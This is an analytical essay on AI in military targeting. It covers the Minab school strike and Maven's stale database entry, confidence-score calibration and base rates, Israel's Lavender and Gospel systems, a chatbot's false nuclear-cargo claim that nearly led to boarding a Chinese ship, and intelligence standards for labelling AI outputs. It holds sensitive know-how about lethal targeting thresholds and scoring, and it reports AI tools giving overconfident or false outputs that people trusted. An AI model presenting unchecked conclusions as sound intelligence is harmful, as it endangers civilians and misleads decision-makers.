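That belief was once reasonable. In 2013, satellite images showed the school building inside the same compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. By 2016, a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Bloomberg's review of commercial images found that builders had apparently finished the walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018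 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school operated openly, but the American targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, which targeting staff rely on. Connecting the two might not have been enough to correct the entry, though. In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), some two dozen senators cite press reports that staff reviewed the site several more times in later years without updating the database.

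The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a *New York Times* finding that targeting officials used satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to explain, because an image from early 2019 should have shown the walls and the soccer pitch. The image may have been older than reported or not sharp enough, or whoever examined it may have been looking for a naval base and mistaken the site for one.

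Before the war, analysts began updating the records but did not finish. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a CNN report that they started with mobile and higher-threat sites and left fixed ones for later. This order makes sense for launchers that can be driven away, but it works badly for a fixed building whose occupants change. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets, including the data on the base beside the school, was more than ten years old.

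The administration then demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which left staff less time to finalise the targets. Work on lists of proposed targets, which had taken hours in past conflicts, took several minutes with Maven. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

The officials said that some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence, and that staff had relied too much on its AI. Nobody has explained where this expectation came from. It was dangerous because people who believe that software is checking the dates have less reason to check them. The Pentagon's civilian protection teams, which the defense secretary had cut by about 90%, did not review the site either.

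### Who had noticed

Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the databases did contain warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed those warnings, according to the report. Two sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

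This may not contradict Bloomberg's account. The warnings were in the platform where staff develop targets, so people who worked mainly in Maven might not have seen them, while the commanders knew and went ahead. Public reports do not establish who saw which warning or whether Maven displayed any.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the failure to update the intelligence and verify the target went beyond negligence, because the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly (Reuters, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, The Straits Times). The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, which are not legally binding.

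According to the mission, the United States relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The same Reuters report includes this, but Bloomberg and CNN do not mention it. If this is right, the old classification was not the only bad information behind the strike. A claim that a particular person is in a building also goes out of date far sooner than a claim about what the building is for.

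By 11 March, The New York Times (2026) had reported that investigators had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might be the cause. Learning from the mistake has taken much longer. The officer in charge of the inquiry reportedly submitted a version in April, and Central Command kept it. An American official told CNN that the command needed to look further because the failures went back years. In November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) still relied on the available evidence to assess the strike's legality.

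After a notable strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered that review for Minab, Cohen reports. One official said the internal investigation was meant to replace it. Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, while other commanders were still launching strikes. Some of those commanders were presumably using the same database, where the entries for other buildings could have the same fault.

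### A wrong record, correctly displayed

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of what goes into Maven. An officer preparing a list of targets is unlikely to have read the contract, and the same two people said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

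On the public evidence, Palantir's reply is correct in a narrow sense. A model errs when it produces a false result from good data, for instance by labelling a picture of a school as a barracks. Nothing published so far suggests that this happened at Minab. The database held a false classification, and Maven passed it on unchanged. The Minab entry would have passed a test of whether Maven displays what is in the database.

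The two failures need different repairs. Developers can fix a model's errors with more training pictures and better tests. Retraining would not fix the Minab entry, which needed an analyst with the authority to change it, a link between the 2019 note and the main database, and a rule for how old an entry can get before someone must check it again. The government is responsible for those repairs. Blaming "the AI" for the strike would direct attention and money to the model instead.

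But Maven did more than display the entry, because the site came out of the process as a recommended target. Software that ranks targets could reasonably give less weight to an entry that nobody has verified for years, or leave it unranked. Palantir and the Pentagon share that design decision, whatever the contract provides about data.

Palantir seems to have accepted part of this point. After the strike, it added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The tools have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. There are no public figures on how many they miss or how often they raise false alarms.

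At Minab, these tools could have found the discrepancy if they had had access to the analyst's note or a commercial image from 2018. If they had compared the entry only with records copied from it, everything would have matched. Staff may also take the absence of a flag to mean that the intelligence is sound, as some of Maven's users did before Maven had such tools.

### What a date on the screen could have changed

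Suppose Maven had shown a notice beside the Minab site: "Revolutionary Guard facility. Unverified for more than ten years." Anyone who expected the software to flag old intelligence would have seen that this entry was old. An analyst with a few minutes to spare might have opened a recent image, which would have shown the painted walls and the pitch. A legal adviser would have had a specific reason to ask what the staff had done to verify the target, as Article 57 requires.

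A notice would also have affected the responsibility of whoever approved the strike. A commander who sees only "Revolutionary Guard facility" can say afterwards that the staff's information was wrong, but one who has read "unverified for more than ten years" knew of the risk. The UN mission's finding of recklessness is based on that kind of knowledge.

The notice could not have shown that the building was a school, because the age of the information alone does not show what has changed, or whether anything has. It also would not have retrieved the 2019 note from the system where it was stored.

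A notice might not have stopped the strike, because the targeting platform already had similar warnings, which reportedly instructed staff to verify the information again. A Bulgarian summary of CNN's reporting, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, adds that a senior officer had to approve a site before it could go on the strike list. The site was added despite the warnings and the approval requirement.

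One likely reason is that the warnings were so common. If, to take an invented figure, 600 of the first 1,000 targets carried the same notice, it would have been almost no help to a commander in working out which of the 600 was a school. Acting on every notice would have meant cancelling or postponing more than half of the opening attack. Ignoring them all was quicker, and most of the 600 may well have been what the database entries described.

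A notice about this particular building would have been much harder to ignore. It could have read "Wall and separate entrance since 2017; play markings in 2018; analyst reports possible school, 2019", which gives a reason to doubt this target without casting doubt on the other 599. To write it, a person or program would have had to combine three pieces of information that already existed in different places.

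A firm rule would have done more than either notice. If no one could add a site to the list until an analyst had compared its entry with a recent image, the Minab entry would have had to wait for that comparison. But staff who could not check every site in time would have had fewer targets ready for the first day.

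## What does a confidence score tell a commander?

A confidence score, such as "truck, 84%", appears to account for every kind of fault, whereas a notice about a record's age covers only one. A commander will naturally read the score as an 84% chance that the object is a truck. That reading is sometimes correct, but nobody can tell whether it is from the number alone.

### Where the number comes from

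An image classifier calculates a raw value for each label it was built to use. Suppose that for one object in the walled compound the values are 4 for "truck", 2 for "tank" and 1 for "bus". A formula called softmax turns them into scores between 0 and 1:

score for "truck" = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e¹) = 54.6 / 64.7 = 0.84

"Tank" gets 0.11 and "bus" 0.04. Before rounding, the scores add up to 1 for any picture, so the formula has no way to indicate "none of these".

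Training does not ensure that 84% of the objects given a truck score of 84% are trucks. Large networks are often overconfident, because training can keep raising the scores of the correct labels even after the network labels its training pictures correctly.

Even if "truck, 84%" is exactly right, it covers only the detection and not any inference about whose truck it is.

### Comparing scores with results

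To find out what a score is worth, developers compare it with results. A tool is calibrated if, for every score p:

P(output is correct | score = p) = p

Outputs scored at 80% should be right 80% of the time. In an invented test, analysts checked 1,000 detections made in clear weather and 1,000 made in dust, with the same spread of scores in each group.

| Score shown | Detections in each weather | Correct in clear weather | Correct in dust |
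|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 (60%) | 82 (41%) |
| 80% | 500 | 405 (81%) | 260 (52%) |
| 95% | 300 | 282 (94%) | 189 (63%) |

One common summary of calibration is the average gap between score and result across the rows, weighted by the number of detections in each. The average is less than 1 percentage point in clear weather and about 27 points in dust, so a developer who tested only on clear days could honestly describe the tool as well calibrated.

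Developers can often correct overconfidence by dividing all the raw values by a constant, chosen so that the scores match the test results. Dividing by 2 would lower the truck's score from 84% to 63%, and "truck" would still come first. But a constant chosen using pictures from clear days would not correct the scores in dust. For that, developers need dusty pictures and someone who knows what was in them, and in a war that knowledge is usually harder to get than the pictures.

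A tool can also be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If 2% of the adults in a city are fighters, software that gives every adult a score of 2% is calibrated, but it doesn't help a commander tell fighters from anyone else.

### One flag in a million people

Calibration can also fail when the base rate changes, even if the tool's error rates stay the same. Suppose a city has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters. A tool flags 90% of the fighters, which is 18,000 people, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 980,000 adults, which is 9,800 people. Of the 27,800 people flagged, 18,000 are fighters, or about 65%.

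The share of fighters among those flagged is lower than most people would expect from a tool that finds 90% of fighters and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. This is because there are 49 times as many non-fighters as fighters, so even 1% of non-fighters is a lot of people. If the tool wrongly flags 10% of non-fighters, the number of false flags rises to 98,000 and the share of fighters among those flagged falls to about 16%.

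The general formula, with b for the base rate, s for the share of fighters the tool flags and f for the share of others it flags, is:

P(fighter | flagged) = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

In a camp where half the people are fighters, the first version of the tool would be right about 99% of the time. If developers tested it there and based its scores on the results, a commander in the city would see "99%" beside people who had a 65% chance of being fighters.

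### Where to set the threshold

Software that scores everyone needs a threshold above which it flags a person. Lowering the threshold catches more fighters but also flags more civilians. Here is how that might look for one tool in the same city.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Civilians flagged | Fighters among the flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12,000 | 8,000 | 980 | 92% |
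| Middle | 18,000 | 2,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| Low | 19,400 | 600 | 98,000 | 17% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 6,000 fighters and 8,820 civilians, or about 1.5 civilians for each extra fighter. Lowering it from middle to low adds only 1,400 fighters but 88,200 civilians, or 63 for each extra fighter. Someone who looked only at the share of fighters found (60%, 90%, 97%) would see steady improvement.

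Every number in this table can come from data, but choosing a row is a value judgement about how bad it is to miss a fighter compared with putting a civilian in danger. The choice also depends on what happens to flagged people. The middle threshold may be reasonable if a flag means that an analyst spends an hour on the evidence, but it would be very hard to defend if a flag leads almost directly to a bomb. A developer who ships the software with a default threshold has already made part of this judgement for the commander.

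### Two reports, or one report twice

Staff normally look for other evidence before they act on a flag or a score. How much this helps depends on whether the evidence is independent.

Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that the compound stores missiles, or odds of 1:4. An informer then reports missiles there, and the analysts judge that such a report is four times as likely if the missiles are there as if they are not. The report therefore multiplies the odds by four, to 4:4, or 50%. An independent radio intercept that is equally strong evidence multiplies them by four again, to 16:4, or 80%.

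If the second report is a copy of the informer's, it adds nothing, and the probability stays at 50%. An analyst who counts it as new evidence will put it at 80%. Copies are hard to recognise after several offices have reworded them and a language model has summarised them. Many cases fall in between. If two informers heard the same rumour, for example, the right probability is somewhere between 50% and 80%.

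Software can make the same mistake on a much larger scale. If a tool raises a man's score because he phones a known fighter, and again because he is in a chat group with that fighter, it may be counting the same friendship twice.

### Lavender

All of these problems come up in the dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system that press accounts describe as scoring people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham (2024), in an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify these unnamed sources.

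The 10% error figure for Lavender is a percentage of the people it flagged. According to Abraham, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the system. In the invented city, by contrast, the system wrongly flagged 10% of all civilians, and only 16% of the people it flagged were fighters. An officer who hears that a system has a 10% error rate should ask what it is a percentage of.

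A 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean that about 3,700 were wrongly marked. If the sample was 300 people chosen at random, sampling error alone means the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2,400 to 5,000. There are also reasons to think it was higher than 3,700.

One problem is the definition of affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing because Hamas also ran Gaza's government. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers. If the people checking the sample used a similarly loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified.

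The threshold also matters. A senior officer, called B. in the article, said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the system then included police and civil defence staff. The 37,000 figure was a peak, and B. said the total kept changing with the threshold. A 90% result at one threshold does not carry over to a lower one, because lowering the threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them.

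It is also unclear whether a Lavender score of 80 ever meant an 80% probability. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, explains the likely method in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org. The software starts with a few confirmed militants and a large unclassified population. It looks for patterns that the confirmed cases share, measures how closely everyone else resembles them, and converts the resemblance into a score from 1 to 100. Turning that score into a probability would again require an estimate of the base rate, the share of the unclassified population who are militants.

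The war probably changed what the scores meant. A Washington Post investigation published in December 2024 reported that a person's score could rise if they frequently changed addresses and phone numbers. In peacetime that may be a useful sign that someone is hiding, but once bombing has driven much of a population from its homes, many civilians do the same. A score calibrated before the war would then be too high for them unless someone corrected it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

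Corroboration could have caught many of the errors. Two people told the Post that the military used to require two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and reduced this to one at the start of the war. The invented city roughly illustrates the possible effect. If 65% of flagged people are fighters and each independent confirming report multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by four, about 3% of those with two reports are wrongly flagged, compared with 12% of those with one and 35% of those with none.

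The Post's sources also said that at certain times staff had to confirm only that the target was male. In the invented city, this check would raise the share of flagged people who were correctly flagged from 65% to 79% if half the wrongly flagged people were women, but would barely change it if nearly all of them were men.

### What the Israeli military disputes

Israel's military rejects much of this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as "a general-purpose database" that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. The IDF says that staff regularly verify the data and that being listed in the database is not enough to make someone a target. Under IDF rules, an analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. In a reply to the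 Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

This conflict may partly reflect a difference between rules and practice. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, found that checking varied from unit to unit. Some officers confirmed a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did it. The Post likewise reported that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or a related system took from three minutes to five hours, so Abraham's figure of 20 seconds should not be taken as typical of every unit.

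A difference between rules and practice cannot explain the disagreement about prediction, because the software either scores people or does not. Kingsley describes Lavender as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, some of them out of date, which is closer to the military's description. But three people told the Post about a score, and Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli military data scientist described rating people by their similarity to known militants and then setting a threshold. The lecture is the strongest evidence because it came from the military before the controversy, although the speaker did not name the system. The Post and +972 may have shared some anonymous sources, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears. The military probably had software that scored people, but how much individual units relied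 on it is much less certain.

More recent claims have not settled the matter. In *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, an interviewee gives Lavender's margin of error as 15% and says it linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* notes that the earlier figure was 10% and criticises the film for leaving out independent verification. The number of phones is also hard to compare with the earlier count of people, because one person may have several phone numbers. The Jewish Chronicle's opinion article *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* objects that the film seems to present practices from the first weeks of the war as if they had continued throughout. Abraham's 2024 article had said that the army was no longer mass-producing junior targets to bomb in their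 homes.

### The Gospel

Unlike Lavender, which dealt with people, a second Israeli system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", mainly suggests buildings and other physical objects. The IDF says that it combines data from separate sources to point an analyst to objects that may have a military use, and that the analyst must then examine the basis for each suggestion. The Washington Post reports that Aviv Kohavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and the machine produced 100 a day.

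The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found after the 2021 Gaza war that the system had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because analysts had thrown away the cases they had examined and rejected. Developers need those cases to measure how often a tool raises false alarms, so any score is difficult to calibrate without them.

Even a well-calibrated score helps only if the person making the decision can see it. Former officials told the Post that an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. One of the officials doubted that the people who wrote the reports always knew which it was.

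### When a language model says how sure it is

Language models raise a similar problem. If an officer asks a model how confident it is that the compound is a depot, it may output "90%". The model generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the number does not necessarily reflect any calculation about the evidence.

The probabilities that the model calculates for fragments of text measure only how likely the wording is. If "depot", "store" and "warehouse" all express the same answer, its probability may be split among them. Developers can also put the same question to the model twenty times and count how often the answers agree. This catches some guesses, but the model may give the same false answer all twenty times, so agreement is not independent confirmation.

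Training affects how far a model's stated confidence can be trusted. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after its initial training on text, but much less so after further training to make it a useful assistant. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions released in 2025, researchers asked leading models to state their confidence in each answer. The models got most of the questions wrong, usually with high stated confidence. The organisers had chosen questions that leading models failed, so the result overstates the problem for ordinary questions, although intelligence staff also tend to save their hardest questions for a new tool.

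Developers can train for better calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, MIT, 2025) found that rewarding a model only for correct answers made its stated confidence less reliable. The researchers added a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that says 90% and is wrong loses 0.81, while one that says 60% and is wrong loses 0.36. Calibration improved and accuracy hardly changed, though the improvement in calibration was smaller on unfamiliar kinds of question.

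These models are no longer the newest, so their exact figures are weak evidence about the ones now in use. A headquarters would need to test its own model on the kinds of questions it asks, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Letting the tool say "I don't know"

A tool can also decline to answer. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking by correct answers alone would put the older model first, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

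The simplest way to make a classifier abstain is to show a label only when its score is above a set level. If the system showed only detections with a score of 95%, its labels would be right 94% of the time in the clear weather of the earlier table, but only 63% of the time in dust.

Conformal prediction, a more careful method, gives a set of possible answers instead of one. Suppose developers have 99 pictures with known contents and want the set to include the true label at least 90% of the time. For each picture, they note the score the tool gave to the true label. They rank these scores from highest to lowest and take the 90th, which might be 20%. For every new picture, the tool shows all labels that score at least 20%. With the corrected scores for the object in the compound (63% truck, 23% tank, 14% bus), the output would be "truck or tank", so an analyst can see at once that the object's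 identity is still uncertain.

The method works even if the scores themselves are badly calibrated, which is its great attraction. The mathematical guarantee is:

P(true label is in the set) ≥ 90%

The reliability of a confidence score depends on the assumption that new cases resemble the test cases or, more exactly, that the old and new pictures were equally likely to have come in any order. Dust, a new sensor, fresh camouflage or a vehicle the tool has no label for breaks that assumption.

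The guarantee is also an average. If 95% of vehicles are trucks and 5% are ambulances, a tool could include the true label for about 93% of the trucks and only 40% of the ambulances, and still reach 90% overall. Developers can set a separate cut-off for ambulances, but this requires enough pictures of ambulances taken in the conditions where the tool will be used.

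## How should an AI output be worded?

A score or warning helps only if it stays attached to the claim until someone makes the decision. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot's claim reached American commanders with nothing to show where it had come from.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. Ynetnews, relaying the CNN story that disclosed the incident on 18 September, reports that the analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report and then circulated it. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) states that armed personnel were preparing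 to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called the operation off.

Every public account relies on CNN's four anonymous sources, so coverage by more outlets doesn't corroborate the story. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so it is unclear whether the chatbot invented the cargo or misread a real entry. For example, a manifest might just list "vacuum pumps", and some vacuum pumps can be used in either a uranium enrichment plant or a food packaging line.

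According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report was "formatted like any other" and commanders treated it as accurate. This was understandable, because a standard report normally comes from an analyst who has read the sources and thought about them, so readers take the layout as a sign of that work. Once software can produce the same layout in seconds, the layout is no longer evidence that an analyst has done the work.

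The format concealed that the nuclear claim was a conclusion and that a chatbot had drawn it. Readers also could not see which of the mixed sources the conclusion depended on, or that the analyst had missed the error. If the analyst had forwarded the chat itself, it would have looked unprofessional, but any reader would have known that it came from a chatbot.

### What "likely" means

People can agree on a phrase such as "a serious possibility" while disagreeing about the odds it stands for. Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates for most of the 1950s and 1960s, gave an example in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951, American analysts used that phrase to describe the chance of an attack on Yugoslavia that year. A State Department official asked Kent what odds it meant and was startled to hear about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, because he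 had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

Kent proposed tying a few words to numbers, such as "probable" for 75%, give or take about 12 points. He also separated statements by what could support them, using the example of an officer describing an aerial photograph. The officer first says there is an airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is close to plain fact. The officer then says it is almost certainly a military airfield, which is a judgement, although the people who run it know the answer. The third statement, that they will probably turn it into a base for bombers, is a judgement about something that perhaps nobody has decided yet. The label "military compound" on a satellite image combines the first two kinds of statement, because a camera can record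 walls and trucks but not who controls them.

The United States adopted formal standards after two intelligence failures. According to the Belfer Center (2024), a 2004 law drew on the findings of the commissions on the September 11 attacks and on weapons of mass destruction, and led to Intelligence Community Directive 203. The National Intelligence University notes that the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons had used confidence language without explaining it.

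The current version of the directive is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The directive requires analysts who express a probability to use one of two sets of terms, in which each term has a percentage range. British government analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which the UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment maintains.

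| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
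| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The American and British scales are similar but differ most in the middle. An American analyst would call a 42% chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more worrying. Adjacent American bands share an endpoint, so a 20% chance fits two terms. The British scale has gaps between its bands, so an analyst with an estimate of 22% has to round it up or down. The British scale also has no term for exactly even odds.

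These details matter more for an attack than for most intelligence reports. "Civilians are unlikely to be inside" is correct American usage even when there is a 40% chance that they are. The words can also mislead when there are many targets. If staff describe each of 1,000 targets as "very likely" military, and the description is well calibrated, between 50 and 200 of them are not military. A commander who reads the descriptions one at a time will not see that total. The probability range should therefore always appear beside the word, which takes almost no effort.

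ODNI has amended the directive since 2015, and its web page *IC Analytic Standards* lists a revision in June 2023. The amendments made the ombuds who hears analysts' complaints more independent and required annual training in the standards. They did not change the probability scale, and the directive still contains nothing specific to AI.

Some practitioners dislike the scale. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments found that only a tiny percentage used it, and called it restrictive and cumbersome. Analysts often write "likely" and "unlikely", but they don't look up the ranges. The same writer defines "quite unlikely" as less than 30% of the time, which matches none of the directive's ranges. This repeats Kent's problem and is a reason to keep a shared scale, though perhaps a simpler one. The complaint about effort matters less for AI outputs,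 because software can print the term and the range automatically.

### How likely, and how good is the evidence?

ODNI requires analysts to explain two kinds of uncertainty about their main judgements: the likelihood of the event and their analytic confidence, which is their confidence in the basis for the judgement. That basis includes the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood.

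Suppose staff have inspected ten walled compounds with trucks in the yard and found missiles in seven. A fair estimate of the chance that the next such compound holds missiles is 70%. In another country, staff have inspected 1,000 such compounds and found missiles in 700, so their estimate is also 70%. Each staff then inspects five more and finds no missiles. The first estimate falls to 7 in 15, or 47%, while the second falls only to 69.7%.

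A commander who hears only "likely, 70%" cannot tell these cases apart, though they call for different next steps. In the first, the evidence is weak, so a little more information could change the estimate a great deal, and it may be worth waiting for an hour of drone footage. In the second, more inspections of the same kind will hardly help. The staff would need a different kind of evidence, such as a look inside this compound. Without it, the commander has to decide knowing there is a 30% chance the missiles are not there.

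Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences prevents a common confusion. "We have low confidence that the compound is very likely a depot" sounds as though the chance of a depot is low. A longer version is much harder to misread: "The compound is very likely a depot. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on one informer."

Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print*, a critique of how American estimates used the term "analytic confidence", argues that a confidence level makes sense only beside a statement of likelihood and that its official meaning was unclear. The directive gives percentages for "likely" but still does not define high, moderate or low confidence. The reason for a confidence level is therefore more useful to a commander than the level itself, because "one informer, not confirmed", unlike "low confidence", suggests what to ask next.

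AI developers have made the vocabulary more confusing by calling the number beside a label a "confidence score". The number is closer to an estimate of likelihood, and often a poor one, as the truck detections in the dust showed. An officer trained on Directive 203 who reads "confidence 94%" may well take it to mean that the evidence is excellent, when the software may have had only one blurred image to analyse. "Model score" would be a safer name for the number on a military screen.

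### Rating the source

NATO's method for judging evidence is older and quicker to read. Staff give each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the numbers run from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). Staff use F when they cannot judge the source and 6 when they cannot judge the information. A report marked B3 comes from a usually reliable source and is possibly true.

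The source and the information are rated separately because a good source can pass on a bad rumour, and a known liar sometimes tells the truth. An F for the source or a 6 for the information means the staff can't judge it, not that it is bad. A new informer gets an F because the staff have no record to go on, and a new AI tool should get one too until somebody has tested it in the conditions where the staff will use it.

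Software can easily lose or distort these ratings. If a language model summarises a D4 report from a doubtful informer, the summary should keep the D4 rating, however well it reads. A report should be rated 1 only if independent sources confirm it. A fusion tool that counts two copies of one database entry as confirmation would mark even a stale record as confirmed.

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) requires American analysts to cite the most original source that presents the relevant information in a usable form. For the ship, they would have had to cite the report on the manifest and the signals intelligence, not the chatbot's account of them. Analysts also describe factors that affect a source's quality, such as its access, its possible bias and the age of its information. They must do so when the information is significantly older or newer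 than the source's publication date, as when a new report relies on an old photograph. ODNI also encourages a short summary of the whole source base that identifies which sources matter most and which conflict.

Stating the age of the information would have shown that the classification of the school in Minab was a decade old. But the directive applies only to types of product that the intelligence agencies have designated in consultation with ODNI, which may not include entries in a targeting database.

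Directive 206 also requires agencies to keep records of sources that may vanish, including transcripts of chat sessions, for at least a year. ODNI probably meant conversations between people, but the rule makes sense for chatbots too, because without the transcript an investigator can't reconstruct what an analyst asked or what the chatbot answered.

### Existing rules on AI-generated analysis

ODNI took a first step on AI in December 2024 with ICS 206-01, a standard for citing public and commercial information. According to Federal News Network, it covers AI-generated reporting, classification models and generative AI. Pangea Research says the standard treats an AI tool as a source whose reliability the reader needs to assess. For an image model, the reader would want to know its training data, its accuracy and the threshold the analyst applied. For a language model, the version and the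 prompt matter, because a different prompt can produce a different answer.

This approach fits the ship case well, but the standard may not have covered it fully. The chatbot had mixed open sources with secret signals intelligence, and the standard covers only the open sources. ODNI's directives bind the intelligence agencies, so they may not have applied to an analyst at a military command. US officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. Knowing that a tool is official doesn't help much either. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

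Other rules leave the same gap. ODNI's January 2025 directive on AI refers back to Directive 203 on analytic bias. A December 2025 law requires the head of each intelligence agency to track how well the agency's AI performs, but the relevant section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), has no rule on labelling outputs.

A Senate bill would require the Director of National Intelligence to set a policy for labelling AI outputs that help to develop or inform lethal targeting, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615* (2026). The bill would also order one review of how the agencies use AI in targeting and another of how they label information that AI has generated or modified. The House intelligence committee has approved its own version of the year's intelligence bill, ExecutiveGov reports.

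The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would also write much of Directive 203 into law. Most reports that combine several types of intelligence would need a section explaining their sources, uncertainties, assumptions and alternatives. Reports of fewer than 300 words and those for the President's Daily Brief would not need this section. The exemption for short reports is sensible for routine updates, but an urgent message about a target will often be under 300 words too. The general standards would still apply to that message, but the reader would have no fixed place to look for this information.

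### A checklist for an AI output

ODNI, the British government and NATO wrote most of these standards for human analysts, so applying them to software is an inference. The last column of the checklist also marks where an item goes further than the standard it is based on.

| Item | What the output should show | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | What a sensor or person recorded, in plain words | Directive 203, which separates information from judgements |
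| Inferred | Each conclusion, and the evidence or assumption it depends on | Directive 203 |
| Source and date | Where each piece came from and when someone collected it | Directives 203 and 206 |
| Probability | A standard term with its percentage range | Directive 203 and the UK yardstick. Inference: the term should follow tested results, not the raw score |
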